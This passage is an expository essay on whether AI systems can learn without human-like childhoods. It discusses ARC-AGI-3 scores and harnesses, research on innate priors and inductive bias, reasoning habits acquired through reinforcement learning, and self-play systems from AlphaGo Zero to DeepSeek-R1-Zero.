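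The scoring makes this gap look larger than a count of solved games would. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the score for a level squares the player's efficiency relative to a human baseline. A player who takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one who takes ten times as many gets 1%. The baseline is also demanding. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. Even so, scores below 1% meant the models had learned very little about most of the games.

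Inherited knowledge was part of the problem. The foundation examined 160 attempts by two later models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that they kept mistaking new games for old ones such as Tetris and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated one game like Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and wasted its moves as a result. Like the adults with the light-up box, it relied on something it had learned elsewhere. In another game, Opus 4.7 learned that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but never combined the two to copy the target picture.

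Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, the top score in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores from 3 September, 62.7% and 99.9%. The gap comes from the harness, the software that runs the model and controls what it can remember between moves.

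In the standard harness, the model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and it summarises a long history so that the model can go on using it. ARC Prize ran Astra with different amounts of reasoning in each:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
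|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

With its own reasoning available, Astra did almost perfectly at all of these settings. It also cost less to run, $17,332 instead of $26,098 at maximum effort, partly because it didn't have to work out the same things again. OpenAI had found a similar but smaller effect in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long history. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score rose to 38.3%.

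The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because they are all tested with the same kind of memory. The higher score is closer to what Astra can do in ordinary use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. Such harnesses can give very misleading results. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

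Astra's results are strong evidence that a network with a lot of inherited knowledge can still learn something new quickly. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which fits the idea that long pretraining can produce a fast learner. The LittleLearner models could hardly go beyond their training material, but they were far smaller.

Developers could study the format after March, so they may also have trained their newer models on similar puzzles. This wouldn't require cheating, but it would make the games more familiar. When Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on his private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The test didn't include Astra, so it doesn't show how much of Astra's skill would carry over to other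 kinds of problem.

The games also show only what a model can learn in a short time. At the rate assumed earlier, 500 tokens a second, a copy of a model working eight hours a day would produce 1.44 billion tokens in 100 working days. A summary limited to 175,000 tokens, as in OpenAI's July test, could hold only about one token for every 8,000 produced. Much of the record would be repetitive, and the model could search a stored copy for details. But an experienced worker also notices patterns across months of small events, and a summary may leave out those events because their importance wasn't yet clear.

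Notes work better when a later player faces the same situation. Agno, which sells software for building AI agents, claims that notes from GPT-5.6 raised another model's ARC-AGI-3 score from 37.33 to 96.42. The gain could have come largely from instructions for games that GPT-5.6 had already played. If so, the result would be good evidence that models can inherit knowledge with little effort, but not that they can learn new things.

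ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a more direct attempt at continual learning, a system by a developer called Vansh that carries changes to its weights from one game and level to the next. This is closer to what the second premise requires than rereading notes. The system's self-reported score in May 2026 was 63.1% on the public games, while frontier models were still below 1% on the private ones, which appear to be harder. Measuring how much the system benefits from what it learned in earlier games would require running it with its weights reset before every game.

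## Which instincts a learner must start with

A learner with no tendencies would have no reason to notice one thing rather than another, or to expect anything it had seen to happen again. The third premise of the argument from skipped childhoods is that a machine starts with tendencies that make its later experience useful. Hardly anyone thinks a learner can do without them, but people disagree about how many it needs and whether earlier training can supply them.

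### Instincts, knowledge and the learning rule

A starting instinct is a tendency to attend, act or infer in a certain way that a learner has before it has any experience. A learning rule determines how experience then changes the learner. *The Altricial-Precocial Spectrum for Robots* (Sloman and Chappell, 2005) describes an experiment that helps separate the two. Rats readily learned to connect the taste of water with sickness and the ringing of bells with electric shocks, but they couldn't learn to connect noise with sickness or taste with shocks. The rats may have used the same learning rule in every case, connecting a cue with whatever followed it, but their instincts limited which cues they could connect with which outcomes.

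A tendency counts as inherited knowledge only if an earlier learner acquired it. A newborn foal can walk within hours because foals that stood up quickly survived more often and spread their genes. The ability doesn't come from anything its mother learned, so it is an instinct rather than inherited knowledge. Human infants also have instincts, such as an early ability to tell faces apart, and they get inherited knowledge later, when their parents teach them words.

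A pretrained model is harder to classify because it isn't obvious when its own experience begins. If it begins with pretraining, the model's only instincts are in its design, since its weights are still random. If it begins later, with reinforcement learning or the model's first day of work, the model starts with everything it learned in pretraining. For example, it may tend to check its sums because people learned to do this and wrote out their checks. This tendency is inherited knowledge, but by this stage it also works as an instinct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, Plato thought innate knowledge was recollection of a previous existence. If he had been right, people would be in the same position as the model.

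The premise requires only that the machine have useful tendencies by the time it starts work. Where those tendencies come from matters only if training can't produce some of them.

### The case for rich instincts

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought Turing's blank notebook was a bad design for a robot. In *The Well-Designed Child* (1997), he argued that what a child learns depends on the mental structure it is born with, and that evolution has fitted this structure to the world. For example, objects persist when nobody is looking and usually move without jumping from place to place. But a child's eyes receive only flat patches of colour that change shape as the child moves and vanish when something gets in the way. In a 2007 talk with the same title, McCarthy bet that a learner starting from nothing would take a long time to work out from such evidence that solid objects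 exist.

John McCarthy wanted a robot child to start with the idea of a three-dimensional object and with focused curiosity. He also wanted it to expect natural kinds, such as lemons, whose members share properties that nobody has discovered yet. It would work backwards from its goals, reasoning that to do A it must first do B. He didn't insist on copying babies exactly, since an engineer might sometimes do better.

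McCarthy relied on experiments by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who argues that infants have core knowledge, a few built-in systems for understanding things such as objects. In one experiment, which she repeated with two-month-olds in 1993, an object went behind a screen and another came out the other side, just when it would have if the first had hit it. Once the babies were bored, the researchers took the screen away. In one version the first object hit the second, and in the other it stopped short but the second moved off anyway. The babies looked longer at the version without a collision, while babies who hadn't seen the earlier events with the screen looked equally long at both. Babies tend to look longer at things that surprise them, so McCarthy concluded that the first group had inferred a collision they couldn't see.

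That is impressive, but it doesn't show that the expectation was innate, because a two-month-old has already been awake for several hundred hours. *Concept Innateness Concept Continuity and Bootstrapping* (Carey, 2011) discusses a similar problem. Over their first few months, infants get better at seeing a partly hidden object as one whole. Schlesinger and Amso suggested that this might be because infants get better at looking, through changes in attention, eye movements and exploration. Carey agreed that these changes matter, but thought they might work by giving better input to innate mechanisms. A robot's designer would want to know who is right, because building good habits of looking is probably easier than building in a theory of objects.

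Spelke (1998) complained that critics held this research to impossible standards. She also rejected arguments that knowledge of things can never develop through growth alone, before any encounter with them. The example of the foal supports that general point, but it doesn't show what human babies know about objects.

The evidence for inborn behaviour is clearer in other animals. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their biological parents (Zador, 2019, *A critique of pure learning*). Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning, though he calls humans an outlier because they spend so long learning.

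But a genome is far too small to list the connections in a human brain. It has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, each one of four kinds and so worth 2 bits, which makes 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. Naming the neuron at the far end of a connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The full list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, around 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every gene were about the brain. (Zador rounds this up to six orders of magnitude.)

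The genome must therefore carry rules for wiring a brain. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of any size. Zador thinks that having to fit the rules into a small genome, a constraint he calls the genomic bottleneck, may be useful because the rules that fit are likely to be general. He notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so a larger one was possible. A trillion-weight model that takes up two terabytes passes on about 2,700 times as much information as a human genome can hold, and if Zador is right, its successor might be better off inheriting less.

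Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They trained a network with 636,010 adjustable weights to recognise handwritten digits. A much smaller network, with 1,973 weights, served as its genome and learned to generate the large network's weights. The generated network recognised 94% of digits with no training of its own, compared with about 98% after full training.

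The head start didn't make later learning any faster. In a harder task with colour photographs, a network generated from a genome 92 times smaller began at 76% correct, while a network with random weights began at 10%. The first network then improved no faster than the random one did after reaching 76%. A higher starting score without faster improvement wouldn't help a machine progress faster than people.

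Results on new tasks were mixed. A network whose genome came from digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights, but compression helped a simulated cheetah adapt to stronger gravity. Ordinary networks often moved the cheetah forward by tricks such as sliding on its back, while networks generated from a smaller genome made it run normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, the tricks stopped working well, and the compressed networks adapted much faster than direct copies of the ordinary ones. So a compressed inheritance can be better than a full one when the full one includes behaviours that work only in the old conditions.

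### Born competent or born to learn

Biologists call species precocial if their young are competent early and altricial if their young start out helpless. Newly hatched chicks peck for food, and newborn deer can soon run with the herd. Humans, hunting mammals and nest-building birds need a lot of care when young but often end up with more impressive abilities. Sloman, a computer scientist, and Chappell, a biologist, apply the distinction to skills as well as species, since most animals have both precocial and altricial skills.

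A skill is probably inborn when an animal has no chance to learn it, or when learning would be too slow or too dangerous. Young blackcaps migrate alone the first time, and a bird that nests on a cliff could die if its first flight went badly. Learning is more useful when the environment is unpredictable. Prey is less predictable than grass, which may be why predators tend to be less competent at birth than grazing animals. Scientific research is unpredictable and most failed experiments aren't fatal, so a machine that does research should probably rely more on learning than on built-in skills.

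Sloman and Chappell conjecture that an animal born to learn has inborn ways of learning. It would experiment even without a reward, store what it finds as reusable chunks, and combine those chunks in new ways. This could greatly reduce the searching it has to do. If a learner has four basic actions and a problem takes 12 steps, there are 4¹², or about 17 million, sequences to try. If it has already learned six useful three-step chunks, it has ten options at each choice, the four actions plus the six chunks. If four of those chunks in the right order solve the problem, it needs to search at most 10⁴, or 10,000, combinations.

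The two researchers present this as conjecture and say very little about how the mechanisms would work. But the idea makes the case for rich instincts more relevant to machines, because the most useful instincts for research may be habits of exploring rather than facts about the world.

### What people bring to a new game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people gain from the expectations they bring to a game. These expectations, called priors, can be innate or learned. The researchers built a game in which a player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and reaches a door. Nobody told the players the goal. They then made versions that looked or worked differently but kept the same shortest route, and recruited 120 new people for each.

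| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Background hides what players can walk on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Dangers look like treats, and the key and door look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
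| Same hidden background, and no two platforms or ladders match | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of the 120 players did. People who couldn't recognise a key still did fairly well if they could see that something was there, because they went to look at it. Hiding the objects among decoys prevented this, and it slowed players more than hiding what the objects were. When players lost all the visual cues, their movements became almost random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep people playing, so the average of 20 minutes may understate the difficulty.

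The researchers also tested a reinforcement-learning agent, but on a simpler game because the full one was too hard for the agents of 2018. Hiding what the objects were, where they were, or what the agent could climb made no significant difference, since the agent started with no knowledge of these things. But it took nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same weights all over a picture. This design gave the agent its one built-in instinct, to treat similar patches alike, which didn't help when similar things looked different.

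The most important cues were also the ones children start using earliest. Infants seem to have a basic notion of objects by two months and to group things by similarity at three to five months, while quick recognition of particular objects comes at about 18 to 24 months. The match is suggestive, but it rests on only a few kinds of cue. The players were also adults, who had learned some of what they knew, such as that keys open doors. The experiment therefore shows that expectations matter a great deal, but not whether people are born with them.

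### The case for a general learner

Sutskever doubts that instincts explain most of the difference between people and machines. He told Patel that evolution has probably equipped us well for vision, hearing and movement, since our ancestors have needed these for hundreds of millions of years. A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours may depend on that inheritance. But people also quickly and reliably learn mathematics and programming, which arose far too recently for evolution to have prepared us. He infers that people may "have just better machine learning, period".

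The game experiment gives him some support. In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses, made in just under a minute, while the agent needed about 4 million. At the same pace, the people who spent 20 minutes on the full game without visual cues would have pressed about 60,000 keys, and the agent needed more than 60 times as many on the easier game. The players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals, so better learning may not explain the whole gap. The agent is also eight years old, and later ones may do better.

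The usual reply to Sutskever is that new skills reuse old abilities. Zador quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it worked only because much older knowledge of seeing and moving supports it. McCarthy similarly wrote that all our capabilities are elaborations of those present in an animal, in a passage that appears in the University of Southampton course discussion *McCarthy*. On this account, someone who learns geometry draws on an old sense of space.

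Abilities that evolved long ago seem to make some subjects easier without setting a firm limit on what people can learn. People are somewhat worse at mathematics that doesn't fit these abilities. For example, nobody can picture a four-dimensional object, as the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall points out. Yet people can find other ways to represent such objects and predict their properties, and this gets easier with practice.

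Language models also become good at mathematics and programming without an animal's history of seeing and moving. But they need far more examples than people do, so those older abilities might still help people learn from only a few. Sutskever's argument makes it very unlikely that people have an instinct for programming in particular. It doesn't rule out broader instincts that help with many subjects, such as breaking a problem into parts, and it doesn't identify the better learning method he thinks people have. He told Patel that he had opinions about that method but couldn't discuss them freely.

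### Faster learning and narrower learning

Instincts that make learning faster may also limit what a machine can ever discover. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports an argument about inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some conclusions to others that fit its evidence equally well. Every learner needs such a bias, and faster, more effective learning requires a stronger one. But a stronger bias narrows the range of things a learner can learn and makes it more likely to settle for a mediocre answer. The conclusion is that any learner fast enough to be useful must be limited, so no machine can go on improving itself forever.

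Zador illustrates the trade-off by asking what number comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. A learner that considers only straight lines needs just two of these numbers to answer 10. A learner that also considers more complicated curves can't be sure, because the formula 2*n* + (4/3)(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4) gives the same first four numbers but 42 as the fifth. If the true rule is this curve, the learner that considers only straight lines will never find it.

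Dubey and colleagues found a case where human expectations hurt players' performance. They made a very simple game with a robot, a princess and some hidden rewards. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. GPT-5.5 made the same kind of mistake in 2026 when it mistook an unfamiliar game for Breakout.

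Hall answers that the limit applies to individuals more than to communities. One scientist may have the wrong bias and never see past it, but a community includes people with different biases, and sooner or later someone's bias will fit the part of the world they are studying. He cites the maverick Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field. Hall sees no obvious upper limit on what science as a whole can learn, and he thinks people could build machines to work as such a community.

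A small calculation supports him. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 possible rules, and each observation rules out half of those that remain. The learner needs ten observations to find the right one. Now suppose that 100 learners each consider a different set of 1,024 rules and share their observations. After ten observations, about 100 rules remain, and finding the right one takes about seven more. The group considers 100 times as many rules but needs only about 17 observations instead of 10. Real observations rarely divide the rules so neatly, and no scientist can list every possible rule. But considering more rules need not slow learning as much as the argument from inductive bias implies.

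One machine could do the same if its bias were only a preference. It could try straight lines first and move on to curves when the lines didn't fit. Hall mentions an ideal version, Solomonoff induction, which can in principle find any regularity in its data. No computer can carry it out exactly, but it seems possible to approximate it more and more closely.

Hall's answer works less well for a thousand copies of one model, because the copies share the same biases and errors. A developer could train more varied models to get the benefit of a community, but would lose some of the savings from copying.

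### Reasoning habits that a model can learn first

An experiment with language models shows that some instincts are necessary for fast learning but needn't be innate. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, each with about 3 billion weights. The models practised Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved much more than Llama.

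The researchers traced the difference to four habits. They can be illustrated with the numbers 2, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 40:

- **Backward chaining** means starting from the goal. A player might notice that 40 is 5 × 8, so an 8 would be enough.
- **Subgoal setting** means breaking the problem into steps, such as making the 8 from 2, 7 and 9.
- **Backtracking** means giving up an approach that isn't working. If 9 − 7 + 2 gives only 4, the player tries something else.
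- **Verification** means checking a result. Since (9 + 7) ÷ 2 is 8, and 5 × 8 is 40, this answer is right.

Qwen already showed these habits before reinforcement learning, and Llama mostly didn't. Because the two models differ in many other ways, Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the habits caused the improvement by giving Llama training examples that displayed them, then applying reinforcement learning again. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked about as well as examples with right answers, so Llama hadn't simply learned the solutions. Further pretraining on text chosen to include more of these habits had a similar effect.

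Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does already. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts per training round. If it checks its work in one attempt out of 1,000, about ten attempts per round include a check, and training can reward those that succeed. If it checks only once in a billion attempts, the first example will take about 100,000 rounds to appear. Karpathy's early web agent failed for a similar reason.

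This is strong evidence about Countdown, but the game suits these habits especially well. Backtracking and verification mattered most there, and the researchers leave open which habits matter for programming, playing other games or creative writing. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), which adds written criticism to the usual numerical rewards, looks at six habits, including summarising what remains. But it counts each habit only once per answer, so a model that checks every step gets the same count as one that checks only one.

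McCarthy included working backwards from a goal in his list of what a well-designed robot child should start with. Llama learned it from examples. Qwen presumably learned it from its training text, whose writers had probably learned it from other people. Both models inherited this knowledge, and it later worked as an instinct.

### Whether training can supply the rest

If pretraining partly replaces evolution, it may supply other instincts that people get from their genes. Zador's account is consistent with this, since he suggests that training a network could just as well be called "supervised evolution" as "supervised learning".

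GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 fit this view, because the model beat the median human tester on nearly every level without an evolved sense of objects. Researchers could test it on versions of Dubey's game that hide the familiar cues. If it slows down as much as people did, it probably relies on similar expectations.

A network still needs a learning rule and a design before any training. The design can include an instinct, such as a convolutional network's tendency to treat similar patches of an image alike. Pretraining on text can teach only the tendencies that the text reveals. For example, a writer may explain how she checked a proof but not why she felt it was going nowhere.

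Sutskever thinks such feelings may be among the hardest instincts to supply. He told Patel about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever compares emotions to a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever suspects that evolution built part of the human value function into us, and he is unsure whether pretraining can produce an equivalent.

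He also thinks a machine without a value function can learn anything that a machine with one can, only more slowly. The delay matters little in Countdown, where a computer can check an answer at once. But in research, an experiment may take a year to produce a result, so a machine that can't detect failure early would learn from it only once a year.

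## Learning without human teachers

In board games, machines have learned without any human examples, which is the closest they have come to skipping childhood in the strongest sense. These games give a learner much quicker feedback than research does.

### Self-play in Go

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, at the board game Go. Its network had first learned to imitate the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in 2017, described AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself.

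AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a board position and gives two outputs. One is a set of probabilities, *p*, for the possible moves. The other, *v*, estimates who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. The program then repeats a cycle:

1. Before each move, it looks ahead along 1,600 lines of play. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has tried less often.
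2. It counts how often the search took each move, turns the counts into new probabilities, *π*, and uses them to choose its move.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The program records the result as *z*, which is +1 for the winning side and −1 for the losing side.
4. Training adjusts the weights to bring *p* closer to *π* and *v* closer to *z*.

In the last step, training minimises (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖². The first term grows when the network predicts the winner less accurately, and the second grows when its move probabilities differ more from the search's. The third penalises large weights, *θ*, and the constant *c* sets the strength of that penalty.

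The cycle works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network would pick on its own. The network then learns to pick those moves without searching, so the next search starts from better guesses. Even the first, random games are informative because every game has a winner. Both sides are equally strong, so half of the results are wins at every stage of training. Karpathy's early web agent, by contrast, almost never earned a reward.

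AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days, or 19 a second. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

That score exaggerates the benefit of dropping human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two design changes each added about 600 points of Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. For a fairer comparison, they trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours.

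This shows that self-play can beat imitation alone. A program can also learn from human games first and then switch to self-play. AlphaGo Master, an earlier program, did this and beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million self-play games and then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, so it didn't need human games to surpass a program that had used them. We can't tell how much the human games held AlphaGo Master back, if at all, because it also relied on hand-designed descriptions of the board.

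AlphaGo Zero also found things that nobody had taught it, as the fourth premise of the argument from skipped childhoods requires. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then later chose variations that people hadn't known. It learned in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, a way of chasing stones across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

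### AlphaZero and what the rules supply

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Their new program, AlphaZero, played Stockfish at chess and Elmo at shogi. Both opponents were champion programs that relied on features and search rules people had refined over many years.

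| Game | Time to overtake an established program | Opponent in a 100-game match | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| Shogi | under 2 hours (Elmo) | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days' training | 60 wins, 40 losses |

A later page from Google DeepMind (2018) gives 30 hours for Go instead of 8. These times are short mainly because 5,000 processors generated the games. One processor would have needed more than two years to generate the games behind the four-hour chess result. The processors all ran the same network and pooled their games, so AlphaZero benefited from the kind of sharing Hinton describes.

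These programs learned from far more games than a person could play in a lifetime, but they played them much faster. Someone who played five games of Go a day would need about 2,700 years to play 4.9 million. AlphaZero also had to start again for each game, training a separate network from random weights for chess, shogi and Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong, but only its training method was general.

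AlphaZero started out knowing only the rules of a game, but the rules of a board game supply almost everything a learner needs. They determine which moves are legal, who won, and exactly what position follows each move, so the program has a perfect simulator and can look 20 moves ahead without error. A simulator of a messier task that got each step right 99% of the time would get 20 steps in a row right only 82% of the time, and 200 steps only 13% of the time.

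### Why AlphaStar needed human games

StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight, also has exact rules and a clear winner. But DeepMind's program for it, AlphaStar, started by imitating people, learning from 971,000 recorded human games (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

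A StarCraft player has around 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and sees only part of the map. The result comes after thousands of actions, so the result is weak evidence of which ones were good. An agent that acts at random won't build a working army, let alone discover a strategy that depends on one.

Imitation helps so much because it can make success frequent enough for reinforcement learning to build on. Suppose a strategy is rewarded only after 20 correct choices in a row. A learner with a 10% chance of getting each choice right will succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If imitation raises that chance to 80%, the learner will succeed about once in 87 attempts.

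After only imitating human games, AlphaStar was better than 84% of ranked human players. Reinforcement learning against many versions of itself raised that to 99.8%. Human games also influenced this stage, because training penalised agents for playing too differently from humans. Agents that learned without human data did much worse.

A system can also solve this problem without imitating people. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, which is also a long game with a huge number of possible actions, through self-play. But its developers gave it extra rewards for intermediate successes, such as earning gold and killing enemies, and scripted some choices, such as which items to buy. These rewards and scripts contained human knowledge of what tends to win.

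### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero started with

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1-Zero along with its R1 model. Developers had usually shown a pretrained language model some worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero. The model attempted problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and software checked its final answers or ran its code. It earned rewards for being right and for setting out its reasoning in a required format.

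DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and to 86.7% when the model made many attempts at each problem and gave its most common answer. The version of the paper later published in *Nature* gives 77.9% for single attempts. Over the same period, R1-Zero's solutions grew much longer, and it went back over its own work more often.

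R1-Zero's solutions were also hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. The rewards didn't depend on whether a person could follow the reasoning, so training put little pressure on the model to keep it clear. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and first trained it on a few thousand readable worked examples.

The name R1-Zero recalls AlphaGo Zero, but R1-Zero started with far more human knowledge. Its base model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, most of them presumably written by people who were explaining, arguing or solving problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would score 0.1%, and the base model already scored about 150 times that. People also wrote the problems R1-Zero practised on. R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can do without worked examples after pretraining, but not that it can learn without human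 knowledge.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers disagree about how much a model like R1-Zero learns from this training. It might gain new abilities, or it might just become more reliable at using the ones it got from pretraining, such as the reasoning habits that Qwen had but Llama didn't.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. A model with a probability *q* of solving a problem on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k* chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts. If *q* is 1%, 256 attempts give it a 92% chance, so a model may have an ability that a single attempt almost never reveals.

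Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on one attempt, but with enough attempts, often hundreds, the base models solved more problems. Reinforcement learning seemed to make good solutions more frequent while narrowing the range of solutions the model tried. By contrast, distillation from a stronger model let models solve problems they previously could not.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that some of the base models' successes were lucky. The worry is reasonable, since even random guessing has a 23% chance of getting an AIME problem right at least once in 256 attempts. When Wen and colleagues counted only answers with sound reasoning, the models with reinforcement learning still did better. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest problems by hand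 and found at least one sound solution to most of them.

*ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, suggests that the length and variety of training matter. Researchers trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and other tasks. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, though, so the experiment didn't test learning from nothing.

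Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue tried to settle the question in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) by controlling everything their models read. They found that reinforcement learning added real ability if pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. This could explain both sets of results, since a model learns little from problems it already solves and nothing from problems it never solves.

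AlphaGo Zero shows that reinforcement learning can create abilities, since its network started with random weights and had no abilities to bring out. But it had millions of games, a search that improved on the network's moves, and an equal opponent at every stage. Yue and colleagues' finding probably reflects how developers were training language models in 2025 rather than a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

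### Sutton and Patel on learning from people

If learning from experience can create abilities, a developer might do better to skip human text entirely. Sutton defended something close to this view in Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say, but an intelligent agent needs to learn what will happen if it acts. The agent also needs a goal, because without one no action is better than another.

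Patel replied that imitation gives a model a reasonable starting point, from which it gets some answers right, and that reinforcement learning can then build on those answers, as it did in AlphaStar. Sutton didn't think this had to fail, but he said that in practice people who start with human knowledge become attached to it, and methods that scale with computation then overtake theirs. He thought the same would happen to language models, because human data, unlike experience, is limited.

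Patel thought children start by imitating the people around them. Sutton firmly disagreed, saying that babies in their first six months wave their hands and move their eyes with no example to follow. In his view, animals learn by predicting what will happen and by trying things. He noted that squirrels don't go to school, and he considered school an exception that a theory of learning should ignore.

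Patel then brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how culture evolves. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, and no one could work them all out alone. Young hunters have to copy their elders, perhaps with small changes, and knowledge accumulates that way. Sutton agreed, but considered such copying a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals.

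Research on children supports Sutton about movement. *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (Adolph, Cole and colleagues, 2012) found that toddlers at play averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. A parent can show a child that walking is possible, but not which muscles to tighten. The evidence that newborns imitate is also weaker than it once seemed. *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues, 2016) tested 106 babies four times in their first nine weeks and found that they were no more likely to stick out their tongues after seeing an adult do it than after seeing the adult do something else.

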